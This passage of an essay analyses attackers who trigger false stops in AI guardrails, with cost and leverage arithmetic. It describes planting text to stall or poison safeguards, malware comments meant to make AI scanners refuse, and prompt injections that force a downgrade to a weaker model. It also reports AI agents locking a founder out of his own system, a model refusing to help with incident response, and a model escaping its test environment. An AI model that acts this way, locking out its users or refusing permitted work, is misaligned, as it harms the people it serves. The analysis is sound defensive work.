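One possible remedy is to limit how long the guardrail may think, but the designer must then decide what happens when time runs out. A system that fails open lets the action proceed, and one that fails closed blocks it. Zhou and colleagues gave the web agent ten shopping tasks under each policy, with a limit of 30 seconds per check. With no attack, the agent completed five. When the system failed closed, the guardrail blocked 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three. When it failed open, the agent completed six, but in one of them it submitted payment details after ten checks had timed out, so nothing had properly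 reviewed the transaction. Ten tasks are too few to show much about the difference between five successes and six. The 34 blocked actions are clearer evidence that, even with a time limit, an attacker can either get actions blocked or get them through without proper review.

This attack mostly causes delay. The agent waits because the guardrail fails to reach any judgement, not because it judges the risk too high. The delay is not itself a false fallback, but a limit that fails closed turns it into one, since the system then treats a missing answer as a reason to stop. The coding agent, which uses the same model to do the work and rate its risk, was a partial exception. Planted text led the model to rate some harmless actions as high-risk, which it had never done in the clean runs.

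### Protection lost during a stop

When the invoice agent halts, payments are delayed, but a fraudulent invoice is no more dangerous than before. Halting a security scanner can be dangerous, because the malicious program it was examining may then run.

Some malware authors have tried to provoke that kind of halt. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) discusses spyware whose author added passages about nuclear and biological weapons. The security company Socket had found such text in malicious packages on PyPI, a public collection of software for the Python programming language. The passages sit in a comment, which the computer skips, so they don't affect how the spyware runs. They are meant for language models that scan code, since a model that refuses to discuss weapons may stop reading before it reaches the harmful part.

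ESET later found the same trick in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, used in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script was designed to download and install more malware. ESET infers that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system, because the group had checked for well-known analysis tools in other recent attacks.

Neither Schneier nor ESET reports that the text defeated any scanner. The analysis that Schneier quotes concludes that the text could disrupt weak systems, meaning those that pass the start of a file to a language model without marking it as untrusted. It also concludes that conventional detection still works, including methods that search for known patterns or watch what a program does. A company that also uses those methods loses little when the model refuses, but one that relies on the model alone and treats a refusal as a sign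 that the file is clean loses all its protection against that file.

ESET therefore recommends that no single language model be allowed to declare code safe, and that a missing answer lead to further checks. Those checks take somebody's attention, but that is usually less harmful than losing protection.

The invoice company could create the same weakness by letting staff pay urgent invoices by hand, without the fraud check, during a halt. One invoice in a thousand is fraudulent, so each unchecked payment adds an expected loss of $10. But an attacker who halts the agent on purpose can have a fraudulent invoice ready for the staff to pay, and the loss is then $10,000. An average based on accidental halts would not include such attacks.

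### Handing over to a weaker model

Stopping can do much less harm if a weaker system takes over. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1, describes a fallback of this kind. Classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5, and a less capable Opus model answers the blocked ones in the same conversation. Opus 5 handles biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 handles offensive cybersecurity. The user sees a notice, and Opus remains in place for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the original request is still in the conversation and can set off the classifier again.

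The help page does not mention Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, so the details may differ for that version. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may also fall back to Opus 4.8 when a request looks like offensive cybersecurity.

How often this happens depends heavily on the subject. Anthropic tells people with cybersecurity tasks to expect high fallback rates, and says that a large fraction of biology questions that could serve either good or harmful ends still trigger fallbacks in Fable 5. Across all subjects, a June 2026 headline in The Executive Brief, *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, puts the figure below 5% of sessions. That figure is second-hand and predates Anthropic's August update, which reduced the biology fallbacks.

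*Claude's Benchmark Problems* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) reports tests by the evaluation company Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered whatever Fable 5 refused, the pair scored 93.18%. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The harm from refusals therefore fell almost entirely on people asking about a few subjects, and an average over all users would barely show it.

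The replacement is less adequate for harder work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks diverted to it. The two groups of tasks may not have been equally difficult, so the gap is only a rough measure of what users lose.

Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, including those blocked over biology, and says the charge helps disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It charges separately for the Opus answer. Attackers who probe the safeguards with their own accounts therefore pay more, but so do honest users whose questions look suspicious. Developers who build on the model have to set up a fallback themselves, or their programs receive only a notice that the model has stopped. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*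 (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains how to set one up.

An invisible fallback harms users more than a visible one, because the user doesn't know to rephrase the request, choose another tool or distrust the answer. Anthropic originally planned to limit Fable 5's usefulness for developing advanced language models without telling users. After an outcry, it apologised and made those fallbacks visible, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts from a report in Wired.

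An attacker may be able to cause a downgrade on purpose. Anthropic says that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, so content the user never typed can lead to a block. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (2026), by LessWrong contributor hadad, describes how this could help with a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI will read. The attacker includes material about hacking with the instructions, which sets off the classifier. A weaker model then takes over, and it may be easier to trick into following the instructions.

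Anthropic's description supports the first half of this argument. The second half depends on Opus being easier to hijack than Fable in practice, but hadad presents no test of that, and Anthropic describes Opus as having strong safeguards of its own. If hadad is right, S for this fallback must include part of the hazard loss H, because the precaution would leave the user more exposed than having no fallback. A plain refusal would be less convenient for the user but would not give the attacker a weaker target.

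### Stops that do damage

The downgrade is one of three examples that hadad gives of "destructive refusals", in which an AI system's response to a suspicious request harms the user. The other two are writing notes that prevent other copies of the agent from finishing the task, and locking people out of their own systems.

A lockout of that kind had happened a few days earlier, when a group of AI agents shut a company founder out of the company's AI system, for more than 24 hours according to hadad. *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (2026), which the founder's business partner wrote under the name simeon_c, traces the lockout to the training that makes models resist misuse. Neither account mentions an attacker. The agents seem to have made an honest error, and it did a lot of harm because of how they acted on their suspicion.

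A 24-hour lockout would take up a full working day at the invoice company. At $300 an hour, the same rate as for continuous halts, S would be $2,400 and leverage would be 4,800. Under the threshold rule, with H at $10,000, a lockout makes sense only when the probability of fraud is above 24%, while a 20-minute halt makes sense above 1%. An agent that requires no more evidence for a lockout than for a halt is therefore making a mistake, even if nobody is attacking it.

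Attackers make false stops more harmful. If an agent will lock out a user it believes is doing something terrible, then, as hadad puts it, "an attacker only has to make the user look terrible". A planted file or a forged email might be enough. To show how harmful a lockout could be, hadad imagines a hospital where routine maintenance of the medical records system sets off a false alarm about hacking, and the agent locks the records while doctors are performing procedures. Developers train models to hold firm against persuasive objections after a refusal, because people who want to misuse a model make them too. A doctor's explanation might therefore fail to end the lockout.

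In hadad's view, the agent should stop and notify the user, and the company that provides it should decide whether to ban an account or inform the authorities. Defenders of stronger responses could object that a plain refusal leaves a real criminal free to try again. hadad answers that real criminals can run agents in isolated environments where a lockout achieves nothing, so ordinary users would suffer most of the harm. Stopping and notifying the user would keep most of the protection and reduce S, but even a polite stop halfway through the hospital's maintenance could leave the records unavailable.

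simeon_c goes further and suggests removing most cybersecurity safeguards, while keeping the classifiers for biology. The argument is that skilled attackers already get around the cybersecurity safeguards, and that training a model to resist every trick makes it behave as if paranoid near any related subject. That explanation is a conjecture. simeon_c proposes testing it with a series of prompts that range from plainly unrelated to hacking to closely related, and measuring whether models act against their users more often towards the close end. Without such results, the lockout is better evidence for limiting what an agent may do when it stops than for reducing how readily it stops.

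An ordinary refusal can also do damage during an emergency. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an article for the security group Cisco Talos, describes what happened in July 2026 after an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud-based language model to help investigate, and the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open model that the investigators could run themselves, delayed their response. Bianco does not say how long the delay was and works for a company that sells security products, but the account illustrates a general difficulty, since the evidence from a break-in looks much like the material for committing one.

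Hugging Face could switch because its business involves running open models. Bianco recommends that other security teams measure how often their models refuse and arrange a replacement beforehand. A tested replacement might limit the delay to minutes. Without one, a team would have to do the analysis by hand while the intruder was still active.

### The costliest moment

Suppose the invoice agent also submits the company's monthly payroll. Managers approve overtime until late on the last working day, so the agent submits the payroll in the 20 minutes before the bank's 5 p.m. deadline. If it halts then, 240 employees are paid a day late. Urgent transfers and compensation cost the company $40 per employee, or $9,600. With the usual $100, the halt costs $9,700.

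A month of 160 working hours contains 480 periods of 20 minutes, and only one of them is this expensive. If honest errors fall at random, the average cost of a halt is

(479 × $100 + 1 × $9,700) / 480 = $120.

The agent makes nine honest errors a month, so one would fall on the payroll deadline about once every four and a half years. The company could easily have years of records in which every halt cost $100, and no obvious reason to doubt that figure.

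An attacker can choose when to cause a false stop. Many people, including former employees, know when payday is, and a fake invoice costs the same 50 cents whether it arrives at 4:40 p.m. on payday or on a quiet morning.

| When the halt happens | Average loss per halt | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary time | $100 | 200 |
| A random time in the month | $120 | 240 |
| A random time on payroll day | $500 | 1,000 |
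| The last 20 minutes before the deadline | $9,700 | 19,400 |

An attacker who knows the day but not the hour can halt the agent all day with 24 fake invoices, which costs the attacker $12 and the company $12,000. The right value of S for attacks is therefore close to the highest cost that the attacker can predict and cause, while the average is still the right value for budgeting honest errors.

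Accidental false stops are not always random either. The model at Hugging Face refused during a break-in because the break-in produced the material it refused to discuss. A system whose false alarms become more frequent in emergencies has a high average S even if nobody triggers them deliberately, and records from quiet months will understate that average.

The company could tell the agent to be less cautious before the deadline. With S at $9,700 and H at $10,000, the agent would follow the threshold rule and halt only when fraud was at least 97% probable. But a fraudster who learned of this would send the real fraud at 4:40 p.m. on payroll day. Moving managers' overtime deadline two days earlier would be safer. The agent could then submit the payroll with time to spare, so a 20-minute halt on the last day would again cost about $100, however well the attacker timed it.

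## What it costs an attacker to cause a stop

The fake invoice in the running example costs its sender 50 cents. Say that 25 cents is the time to write it, 5 cents is a fresh email address, and 20 cents is the expected punishment, a one-in-10,000 chance of a penalty worth $2,000. These parts of the trigger cost, k, can change separately. A language model can write the invoice for almost nothing, which would halve k and double leverage to 400. If the sender also lives where the police will not act, k falls to the 5 cents for the email address, and leverage rises to 2,000.

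The sender also needs to know what sort of invoice makes the agent halt and have a way to deliver one. Anyone can write to the invoice agent's inbox, so delivery takes almost no effort. Finding out what works may take much more, but the sender has to do that only once.

### Finding a trigger once and using it again

Call the one-time search cost F. After n uses, the attacker has spent F + nk and the company has lost nS, so leverage is

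nS / (F + nk).

The figures below are for an attacker who spends $200 testing fakes on a copy of the agent's software before finding a template that works.

| Uses of the template | Attacker's total cost | Company's total loss | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200.50 | $100 | 0.5 |
| 3 | $201.50 | $300 | 1.5 |
| 10 | $205 | $1,000 | 4.9 |
| 100 | $250 | $10,000 | 40 |
| 480 | $440 | $48,000 | 109 |

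The last row covers a month of continuous halts. With more uses, leverage keeps rising towards S/k (200), and it reaches half that value after F/k (400) uses.

A trigger that works only once therefore gives an attacker little leverage if it was expensive to find. If a company learns to recognise the template after ten uses and discards later copies without halting, it keeps leverage below 5 even though S and k have not changed. But if the attacker publishes the template, the next attacker has no search cost and starts with a leverage of 200. The same template may also work on every company that uses the same agent. In that case n counts the uses against all of them, while each company sees only a few odd invoices in its own records.

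An attacker can still benefit from unreliable triggers. If only one fake in eight halts the agent, each halt costs the attacker $4 instead of 50 cents, but leverage excluding search costs is still 25.

### Making AI safeguards block harmless requests

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often an attacker could make language models' safeguards reject harmless requests. In their main scenario, the victim's software wraps every request in a stored template before sending it to the model. An attacker who gets a short piece of text into that template can make the safeguard block the victim's later requests. The victim's own requests then set off the trigger, so k is close to zero and nearly all the attacker's cost is F.

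The study covers four kinds of attacker. Two insert text into requests, either with full knowledge of the safeguard's internal parameters or with only the ability to query it. The other two tamper with the examples used to fine-tune (further train) a model, so that it refuses either in general or whenever a chosen phrase appears. Possible routes of attack include software flaws that let an outsider overwrite files, doctored templates or training data offered for download, and dishonest insiders.

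The test requests covered general questions, mathematics, programming, logic and reading comprehension. Llama Guard 3 is a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, while the two GPT models refuse requests themselves.

| What the attacker can do | Model | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Insert text, knowing the parameters | Llama Guard 3 | 81.8% to 98.9% |
| Insert text, using queries only | Llama Guard 3 | 51.3% to 86.6% |
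| Insert text, using queries only | GPT-3.5 | 15.5% to 52.7% |
| Insert text, using queries only | GPT-4o | 12.0% to 15.5% |
| Add 10 poisoned training examples | GPT-3.5 | 57.4% |
| Add 10 poisoned training examples | GPT-4o | 2.3% |
| Add 20 poisoned examples and insert a phrase | GPT-3.5 | 77.8% |
| Add 20 poisoned examples and insert a phrase | GPT-4o | 12.5% |

In the study's headline result, about 30 characters of innocent-looking text made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of requests. The attack required knowledge of the model's parameters, which anyone can download. In the other prominent result, 20 training examples made GPT-3.5 refuse 78% of requests, but the attack also required a trigger phrase in each request.

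All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. They also show no steady trend, since GPT-4o was harder to trigger than GPT-3.5, but Llama Guard 3 was on average easier to trigger than the two versions before it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning protected GPT-4o, which is doubtful because GPT-4o does not reason at length before it answers. More recently, Zhou and colleagues' planted text made a coding agent's model rate some harmless actions as high-risk, so the weakness persisted after the models in this study.

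A trigger made for one system works better on closely related systems than on others. Text prepared for Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2 to block 65.8% of requests and the original Llama Guard to block 27.8%, but it caused GPT-4o to block only 0.7%.

Two existing defences made the attack less effective, but with either in place the safeguard caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues advise users who see an unusual number of refusals to inspect the software by hand. Continuous halts would cost the invoice company $2,400 per working day, so if breaking into its template cost $2,000, leverage after one day would be only 1.2. Leverage would take a month to reach 24, and somebody would probably inspect the template long before then.

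### How the threshold sets the price

Many online services lock an account after a certain number of wrong passwords, to stop people from guessing. Anyone who knows the username can therefore lock the owner out by entering wrong passwords on purpose, with one request per attempt. If each request costs the attacker a hundredth of a cent and a lockout costs the owner and the help desk $20, leverage is 40,000 with a limit of 5 attempts and 2,000 with a limit of 100.

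The higher limit also makes a guesser 20 times as likely to find the code. A six-digit code has a million values, so 5 guesses will include the right one one time in 200,000, and 100 guesses will include it one time in 10,000. A thief who used every guess on a million accounts would expect to get into 5 at the lower limit and 100 at the higher.

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, generally require a service to disable a login method after no more than 100 consecutive failures on one account, though agencies may set a lower limit. NIST says this number balances the likelihood of a correct guess, such as of a six-digit code, against the possible need for account recovery. Some services are much stricter. *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020) records an anonymous request that ARIN, which manages internet addresses in North America, stop locking accounts after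 5 failures and move closer to 100, partly because an attacker could lock out the real user.

A service can also make lockouts harder to force, or less harmful, without allowing more guesses. NIST recommends ignoring earlier failures once the owner logs in successfully, so the attacker has to fit all 100 attempts between two of the owner's logins. For biometrics such as fingerprints, its basic rule requires a wait of at least 30 seconds before each attempt after the fifth, up to a limit of 50 attempts, so reaching the limit takes at least 22 minutes. Temporary lockouts reduce S instead of raising k. According to the NIST guidance reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, most automatic lockouts are temporary because of the potential for denial of service.

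Lengthening the code from six digits to eight helps against both guessing and forced lockouts, though the owner has to type two more digits. With eight digits and a limit of 100 guesses, an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the code, a fifth of the chance with six digits and a limit of 5. Forcing a lockout also takes 20 times as many requests.

### Signals that anyone can send

Password guessers have to send several requests, but some systems stop after a single signal without checking who sent it. Polish trains brake automatically when they receive a radio signal called radio-stop, which railway staff use in emergencies. People with no authority to use it had been sending it for years before a series of false signals in August 2023 caused widespread concern. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reports that the signals stopped or delayed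 nearly 100 trains in at least four regions over one weekend. The following Tuesday, unauthorised signals stopped another 25, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023).

The stop signal had no encryption or authentication. In Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways*, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik estimates that $30 of ordinary radio equipment was enough to send it. One attack near Szczecin stopped at least 20 trains, which comes to at most $1.50 per train, and the equipment could be reused. The method was also easy to find. Schneier (2023), in *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains*, quotes Olejnik as saying that people had been describing it on radio and train forums and on YouTube for years.

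The remaining cost was the risk of punishment, which varied widely. Police soon arrested two men, one of them a police officer. *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (Notes from Poland, 2023) reports that they were accused of sending the signal three times on one Sunday morning. But Poland's internal security agency (ABW, 2025) needed several months to catch a man who had been stopping trains on Wrocław's bridges for over a year. Railway accident investigators counted 706 uses of the signal in 2021 and could not identify the sender in 460 cases. Even so, punishment may have been the largest part of k. If a hoaxer stops trains 100 times before an arrest that is as bad for him as losing $50,000, the expected punishment is $500 per stop, far more than the radio costs.

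Estimates of S also differ. The head of PKP PLK, which runs the tracks, says in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that trains continue within minutes, once the driver and dispatcher confirm that the signal was false. Security Affairs describes the Szczecin attack as paralysing traffic for hours. Both may be right, since a brief check for one train can become a long delay when 20 trains stop together.

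The railway could not simply switch the signal off. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the signal had prevented 58 accidents between 2012 and mid-2017, while PKP PLK recorded 1,873 unauthorised uses in the same period. That is about 32 false stops for each accident prevented, which may well be acceptable when the accident is a train crash.

Authentication keeps the signal but makes it harder to fake. The sender's radio adds a code that only authorised equipment can produce, and the train ignores signals without it. An attacker then has to steal a radio, obtain its secret key or recruit someone who has one. The Polish infrastructure ministry told parliament that coding the signal should eliminate unauthorised use (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025).

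Replacing the old radios with digital ones across a whole railway is slow and expensive. Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK* gives the operator's estimate of about 200 million złoty. Hackaday's *Polish Railways Fall Victim to Cheap Radio Attack* (2023) gave 2025 as the expected date for the more secure system. By January 2025, the system covered about 1,600 km of line and the current project was to cover about 13,800 km, but the ministry could not say when the work would be finished.

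The invoice company could do the same much more cheaply by accepting invoices only through accounts it has issued to suppliers. An attacker would then have to take over an account. If that costs $150 and the company suspends the account after three fakes, leverage falls from 200 to about 2. The disadvantage is that this also shuts out honest strangers. A similar rule on a railway would shut out the children in E. Nesbit's novel *The Railway Children*, who have no authority but stop a train by waving red petticoats because they have seen a landslide on the track.

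### Faking a signal and hiding one

Authentication protects a system that stops when it receives a signal, but not one that stops when an expected signal fails to arrive, because attackers can block a message even if they can't forge it. In June 2026 a failure of the digital radio system stopped trains across Germany for about two hours, as Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026) reported. That was a technical failure, but jamming the radio might have the same effect locally. Digital radio could therefore make Polish trains harder to stop with a fake signal while giving attackers a reason to try jamming. A guardrail that blocks an action when its time limit runs out has the same weakness, because an attacker only has to delay its answer.

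In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They discuss two proposed military devices, neither of which exists yet. An "active shield" is a weapon that stays locked unless it detects an enemy attack. "Automatic degradation" locks or destroys some of the owner's key assets, such as military data centres, if it detects that the owner has struck first. Patell and Guest distinguish between the ways an enemy could exploit these devices to disable their owner. The enemy could keep the shield locked during a real attack by hiding evidence of that attack, or trigger automatic degradation by faking evidence of a strike that never took place.

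Patell and Guest argue that hiding a real event is often easier than faking one, because jamming may be enough to hide it, while a convincing fake may need forged sensor data or a false message with valid cryptographic credentials. They make an exception for physical sensors, such as radar and seismic detectors, where producing a false reading may be easier than suppressing every trace of a real event. For example, burnt toast will set off a household smoke alarm, but hiding the smoke from a burning sofa is difficult. The invoice agent resembles the smoke alarm because it judges by appearances, and a stranger can easily make an invoice look suspicious.

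Patell and Guest add that the greater the penalty, the more certain the owner would want to be that an adversary could not manipulate the trigger. In terms of leverage, k has to rise with S. They also suggest that narrow conditions may be harder to fool than broad ones. A missile that disables itself when it crosses a border only has to detect its location, which is simpler than detecting whether somebody has started a war. But narrowness helps only if the attacker does not control the input. If the invoice agent halted whenever a bank account differed from the one on file, anyone who could name a supplier could halt it with a made-up account number.

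### When a bare claim is enough

The caution threshold, S/H, falls as the hazard loss, H, grows. If H has no upper bound, the threshold can fall to zero, and an attacker then needs no evidence. For example, the invoice agent might receive an email warning that its next payment will cause a loss of $1 trillion. If the agent gives such emails a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, the expected loss is $1,000, ten times the cost of a halt, so it halts. A more sceptical agent would not be much safer, because the sender could add three zeros to the claimed loss with no extra effort.

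Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* traces it to a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed into a dialogue. A mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim hands over five dollars. Even a tiny chance that the threat is real seems to make paying the better choice. The five dollars correspond to S and the deaths to H. The mugger's numbers are finite, unlike the infinite reward in heaven that Pascal's wager uses to argue that believing in God is rational.

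The argument depends on whether the threat's probability falls as fast as its size grows. One influential rule for assigning probabilities makes a hypothesis less likely the longer its shortest description is. A few symbols can describe an enormous number, so under that rule the mugger can increase the threat much faster than its probability falls.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a correction called the leverage penalty, where "leverage" means one person's influence over many others, not S/k. If one person decides the fate of N people, hardly any of them can be in that position, so a person should start by assuming a probability of only about 1/N of being the one who decides. Multiplying that probability by N lives gives the same result however large N is, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

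The same arithmetic would protect the invoice agent. If it set the probability that any such warning is true at $1 divided by the claimed loss, the expected loss would always be $1. To raise that to $100, the sender would need evidence about 100 times as likely to appear if the warning were true as if it were false. Such evidence is hard to fake, so causing a stop would again take effort. But Hanson's reasoning is about numbers of people and gives no particular reason to doubt a claim about a large sum of money.

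The penalty can also make a person too hard to convince. In *Pascal’s Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives, snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear. Someone who began with odds of less than one in a googolplex should apparently still think the offer is bogus, because no observation could overcome such odds. If the person multiplies the remaining probability by the number of lives, the evidence affects the decision, but the person then acts on a claim that still seems almost certainly false. Yudkowsky found this unsatisfactory but saw no better candidate. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the EA Forum, defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken, but concedes that penalising large claims would still leave some long-shot gambles looking worthwhile.

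The other common reply is bounded utility, which caps how bad any outcome can be. The threshold then never falls below S divided by that cap. A company worth $50 million can lose no more than $50 million, so the invoice agent's threshold should never be lower than one in 500,000. At a probability of one in a billion, the trillion-dollar email now has an expected loss of 5 cents, so the agent ignores it.

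For a company with limited liability, the ceiling on losses is real. A ceiling is harder to defend when lives are at stake, because any further deaths beyond it count for nothing. A very high ceiling avoids most of this problem but gives little protection. With a ceiling of $1 trillion, for example, the email would still halt the agent.

Few designers would set H to infinity on purpose, but a rule such as "stop if there is any chance of a biological weapon" has the same effect. The spyware authors who added passages about weapons to their code were hoping for such a rule. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is less vulnerable to unsupported claims, because its threshold in the simplified invoice problem is 1 − β, however large the threatened loss. With β at 0.99, a warning that the agent considers less than 1% likely has no effect. But a sender who can push the probability above 1% gets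 the agent to plan as though the disaster were certain.

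## Whether a threshold tuned on ordinary data is still right once attackers arrive

The invoice company trained its agent and set a 1% threshold during months when nobody was trying to stop it. When fake invoices start to arrive, someone will probably call the agent miscalibrated. That could mean its probability estimates no longer match how often fraud occurs, halting is no longer the best response to an alarm, or a different threshold would now cost less. The estimates become wrong with the first fake. Halting remains worthwhile until about 90 fakes a month arrive, and a different threshold may never be better, however many fakes arrive.

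Researchers also use "calibrated" in more than one way. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) concerns guardrails that keep an old threshold after developers update the underlying model. In that paper, a guardrail is calibrated if its threshold still gives the intended rates of true and false alarms, even if its scores are not accurate probabilities. An update counts as damaging if it at least doubles or at least halves the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that set off the alarm. Ten fakes a month would damage the invoice agent by that standard, since they raise its false alarms from nine to 19, but its caution would still save the company $8,000 a month.

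### The agent's estimates

Let m be the number of hostile triggers a month. The agent also halts for one real fraud (h) and nine honest invoices (f), so the share of alarms that are real is

h / (h + f + m).

Without attackers, one of the ten alarming invoices that arrive each month is fraudulent, and an agent trained on data from those months correctly estimates a 10% chance of fraud for each. If attackers add one fake alarm a month, the true figure falls to 9.1%. Ten lower it to 5%, and 90 lower it to 1%. The agent still estimates 10%, because the fake alarms look just like the alarming invoices it was trained on.

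With 90 fakes, the alarm goes off for 99 of the 1,089 invoices that contain no fraud, and the likelihood ratio also falls, from 111 to 11. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, trace such failures to many learning methods' assumption that the data a system receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. An attacker who controls some of the data in either set can easily violate this assumption.

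A common test of calibration would barely detect the problem, because it averages the gap between estimated probability and actual frequency over all inputs. At 90 fakes a month, the agent's estimate is nine percentage points too high on 100 alarms. If its estimates for the other 990 invoices are sound, the average error is 0.8 percentage points. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports that averaging hid missed attacks in the same way. One prompt-injection detector had an average error of 0.06 over all inputs, which would pass a standard audit, but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The company should therefore check the agent's estimates on its alarms separately.

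Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, ties a detector's scores to its false-positive rate rather than to probabilities. A given score then keeps the same meaning, such as one false alarm per thousand harmless inputs, each time a security team retrains the detector. Berlin assumes that malicious inputs change quickly while harmless ones stay fairly stable. Hostile triggers don't fit this assumption. A fake invoice sent only to cause a halt counts as a harmless input, but its sender can change it as quickly as they like.

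Harmless inputs can also differ from the training data when nobody is attacking. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. On harmless prompts from real users, a detector called MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model it was monitoring. At those rates, the invoice agent would have 21 to 49 false alarms a month instead of nine even with no attacker, so a jump in false alarms doesn't prove that an attack is under way.

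The company could retrain the agent on recent months, fakes included, which would correct the estimates for those months but also let a fraudster manipulate later ones. Suppose the fraudster sends 100 fakes in March, for $50. Only one alarm in 110 is then real, so the retrained agent gives alarming invoices a 0.9% chance of fraud. That is below the threshold, so in April the agent pays them all, including the fraudster's real one. Barreno and colleagues call this type of attack "causative" because it works through the training data. The person who checks each halt can prevent it by marking suspected fakes, which the company then leaves out of the training data. The agent's estimates would stay too high during an attack, but that does no harm while halting is still the right response.

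### Whether halting still pays

An alarm that is real 5% of the time calls for the same response as one that is real 10% of the time, because both figures are above 1%. To find where the response should change, compare halting at every alarm with ignoring every alarm. Assume that a fake does no harm if the agent pays it, perhaps because the bank account on it does not exist. Halting costs (h + f + m)S a month and ignoring costs hH, so halting is cheaper as long as

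m < hH/S − h − f.

For the invoice agent, the right-hand side is 100 − 1 − 9 = 90. At that value, 1% of alarms are real, which equals the caution threshold, S/H.

| Hostile triggers a month | Share of alarms that are real | Cost of halting at every alarm | Cost of ignoring every alarm | Value of the alarm | Attacker's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $1,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $0 |
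| 10 | 5% | $2,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 | $5 |
| 45 | 1.8% | $5,500 | $10,000 | $4,500 | $22.50 |
| 90 | 1% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $45 |
| 200 | 0.5% | $21,000 | $10,000 | −$11,000 | $100 |
| 470 | 0.2% | $48,000 | $10,000 | −$38,000 | $235 |

In the last row, halts fill the whole working month.

Each fake reduces the alarm's value by $100 without changing the right response. At 89 fakes a month, the company should still halt at every alarm, though the alarm is then worth only $100. A manager who checks only whether halting is still the right decision will see no change until almost all the benefit is gone.

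The same calculation applies to the radio signal that stops Polish trains. The signal caused about 32 false stops for each accident it prevented, so ignoring it would have been better only if an accident cost less than about 33 times as much as a stop.

### The attacker's bill

An attacker who wants to wipe out the alarm's value has to pay k for each of the triggers up to the break-even point:

k × (hH/S − h − f) = (hH − (h + f)S) / (S/k).

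The numerator on the right is the alarm's value in a month without attackers, and the denominator is leverage. For the invoice agent, an attacker therefore has to spend $9,000/200, or $45 a month, to cancel out the alarm's value. If the attacker spends more than that and the company can't switch off the agent's caution, the company loses more than it would with no alarm.

This formula follows from the assumptions of the example and is not a published finding. It assumes that every trigger causes one halt costing S, that the reviewer catches every real fraud, and that real frauds keep arriving at the same rate. It also assumes that the agent can't tell a fake from any other alarming invoice until it has halted.

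The formula suggests that better detection of ordinary fraud hardly protects the company against this attack. If the company improved the agent until no honest invoice set off the alarm, the alarm would be worth $9,900 a month, but the attacker's bill would rise only from $45 to $49.50. The $5 deposit for unfamiliar senders, which raises the trigger cost to $5.50, would increase the bill from $45 to $495. Poor accuracy does help the attacker. The worst of Tehabsim and colleagues' results for MTK would imply 49 false alarms a month from honest invoices, which would lower the bill to $25.

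Relaxing the other assumptions can raise or lower the amount the attacker must spend. If the reviewer catches only 80% of frauds, the alarm is worth $7,000 before any attack, and the attacker needs only $35 to cancel that value. If the attacker has to spend $200 searching for a fake that works, the total for the first month is $245. Timing matters most, since one halt just before the payroll deadline costs $9,700, so a single 50-cent fake can cancel the alarm's value for the month.

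Some alarms are worth keeping even under continuous attack. If a fraud cost $100,000 and leverage stayed at 200, the formula would put the attacker's bill at $495 for 990 fakes. But only 480 halts fit into a working month, and together they cost $48,000, so the company would be better off keeping the alarm even if the agent did nothing but halt. In general, an attacker can make an alarm worthless only if the maximum monthly cost of halts exceeds the monthly hazard losses that the alarm prevents.

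### When a higher threshold helps

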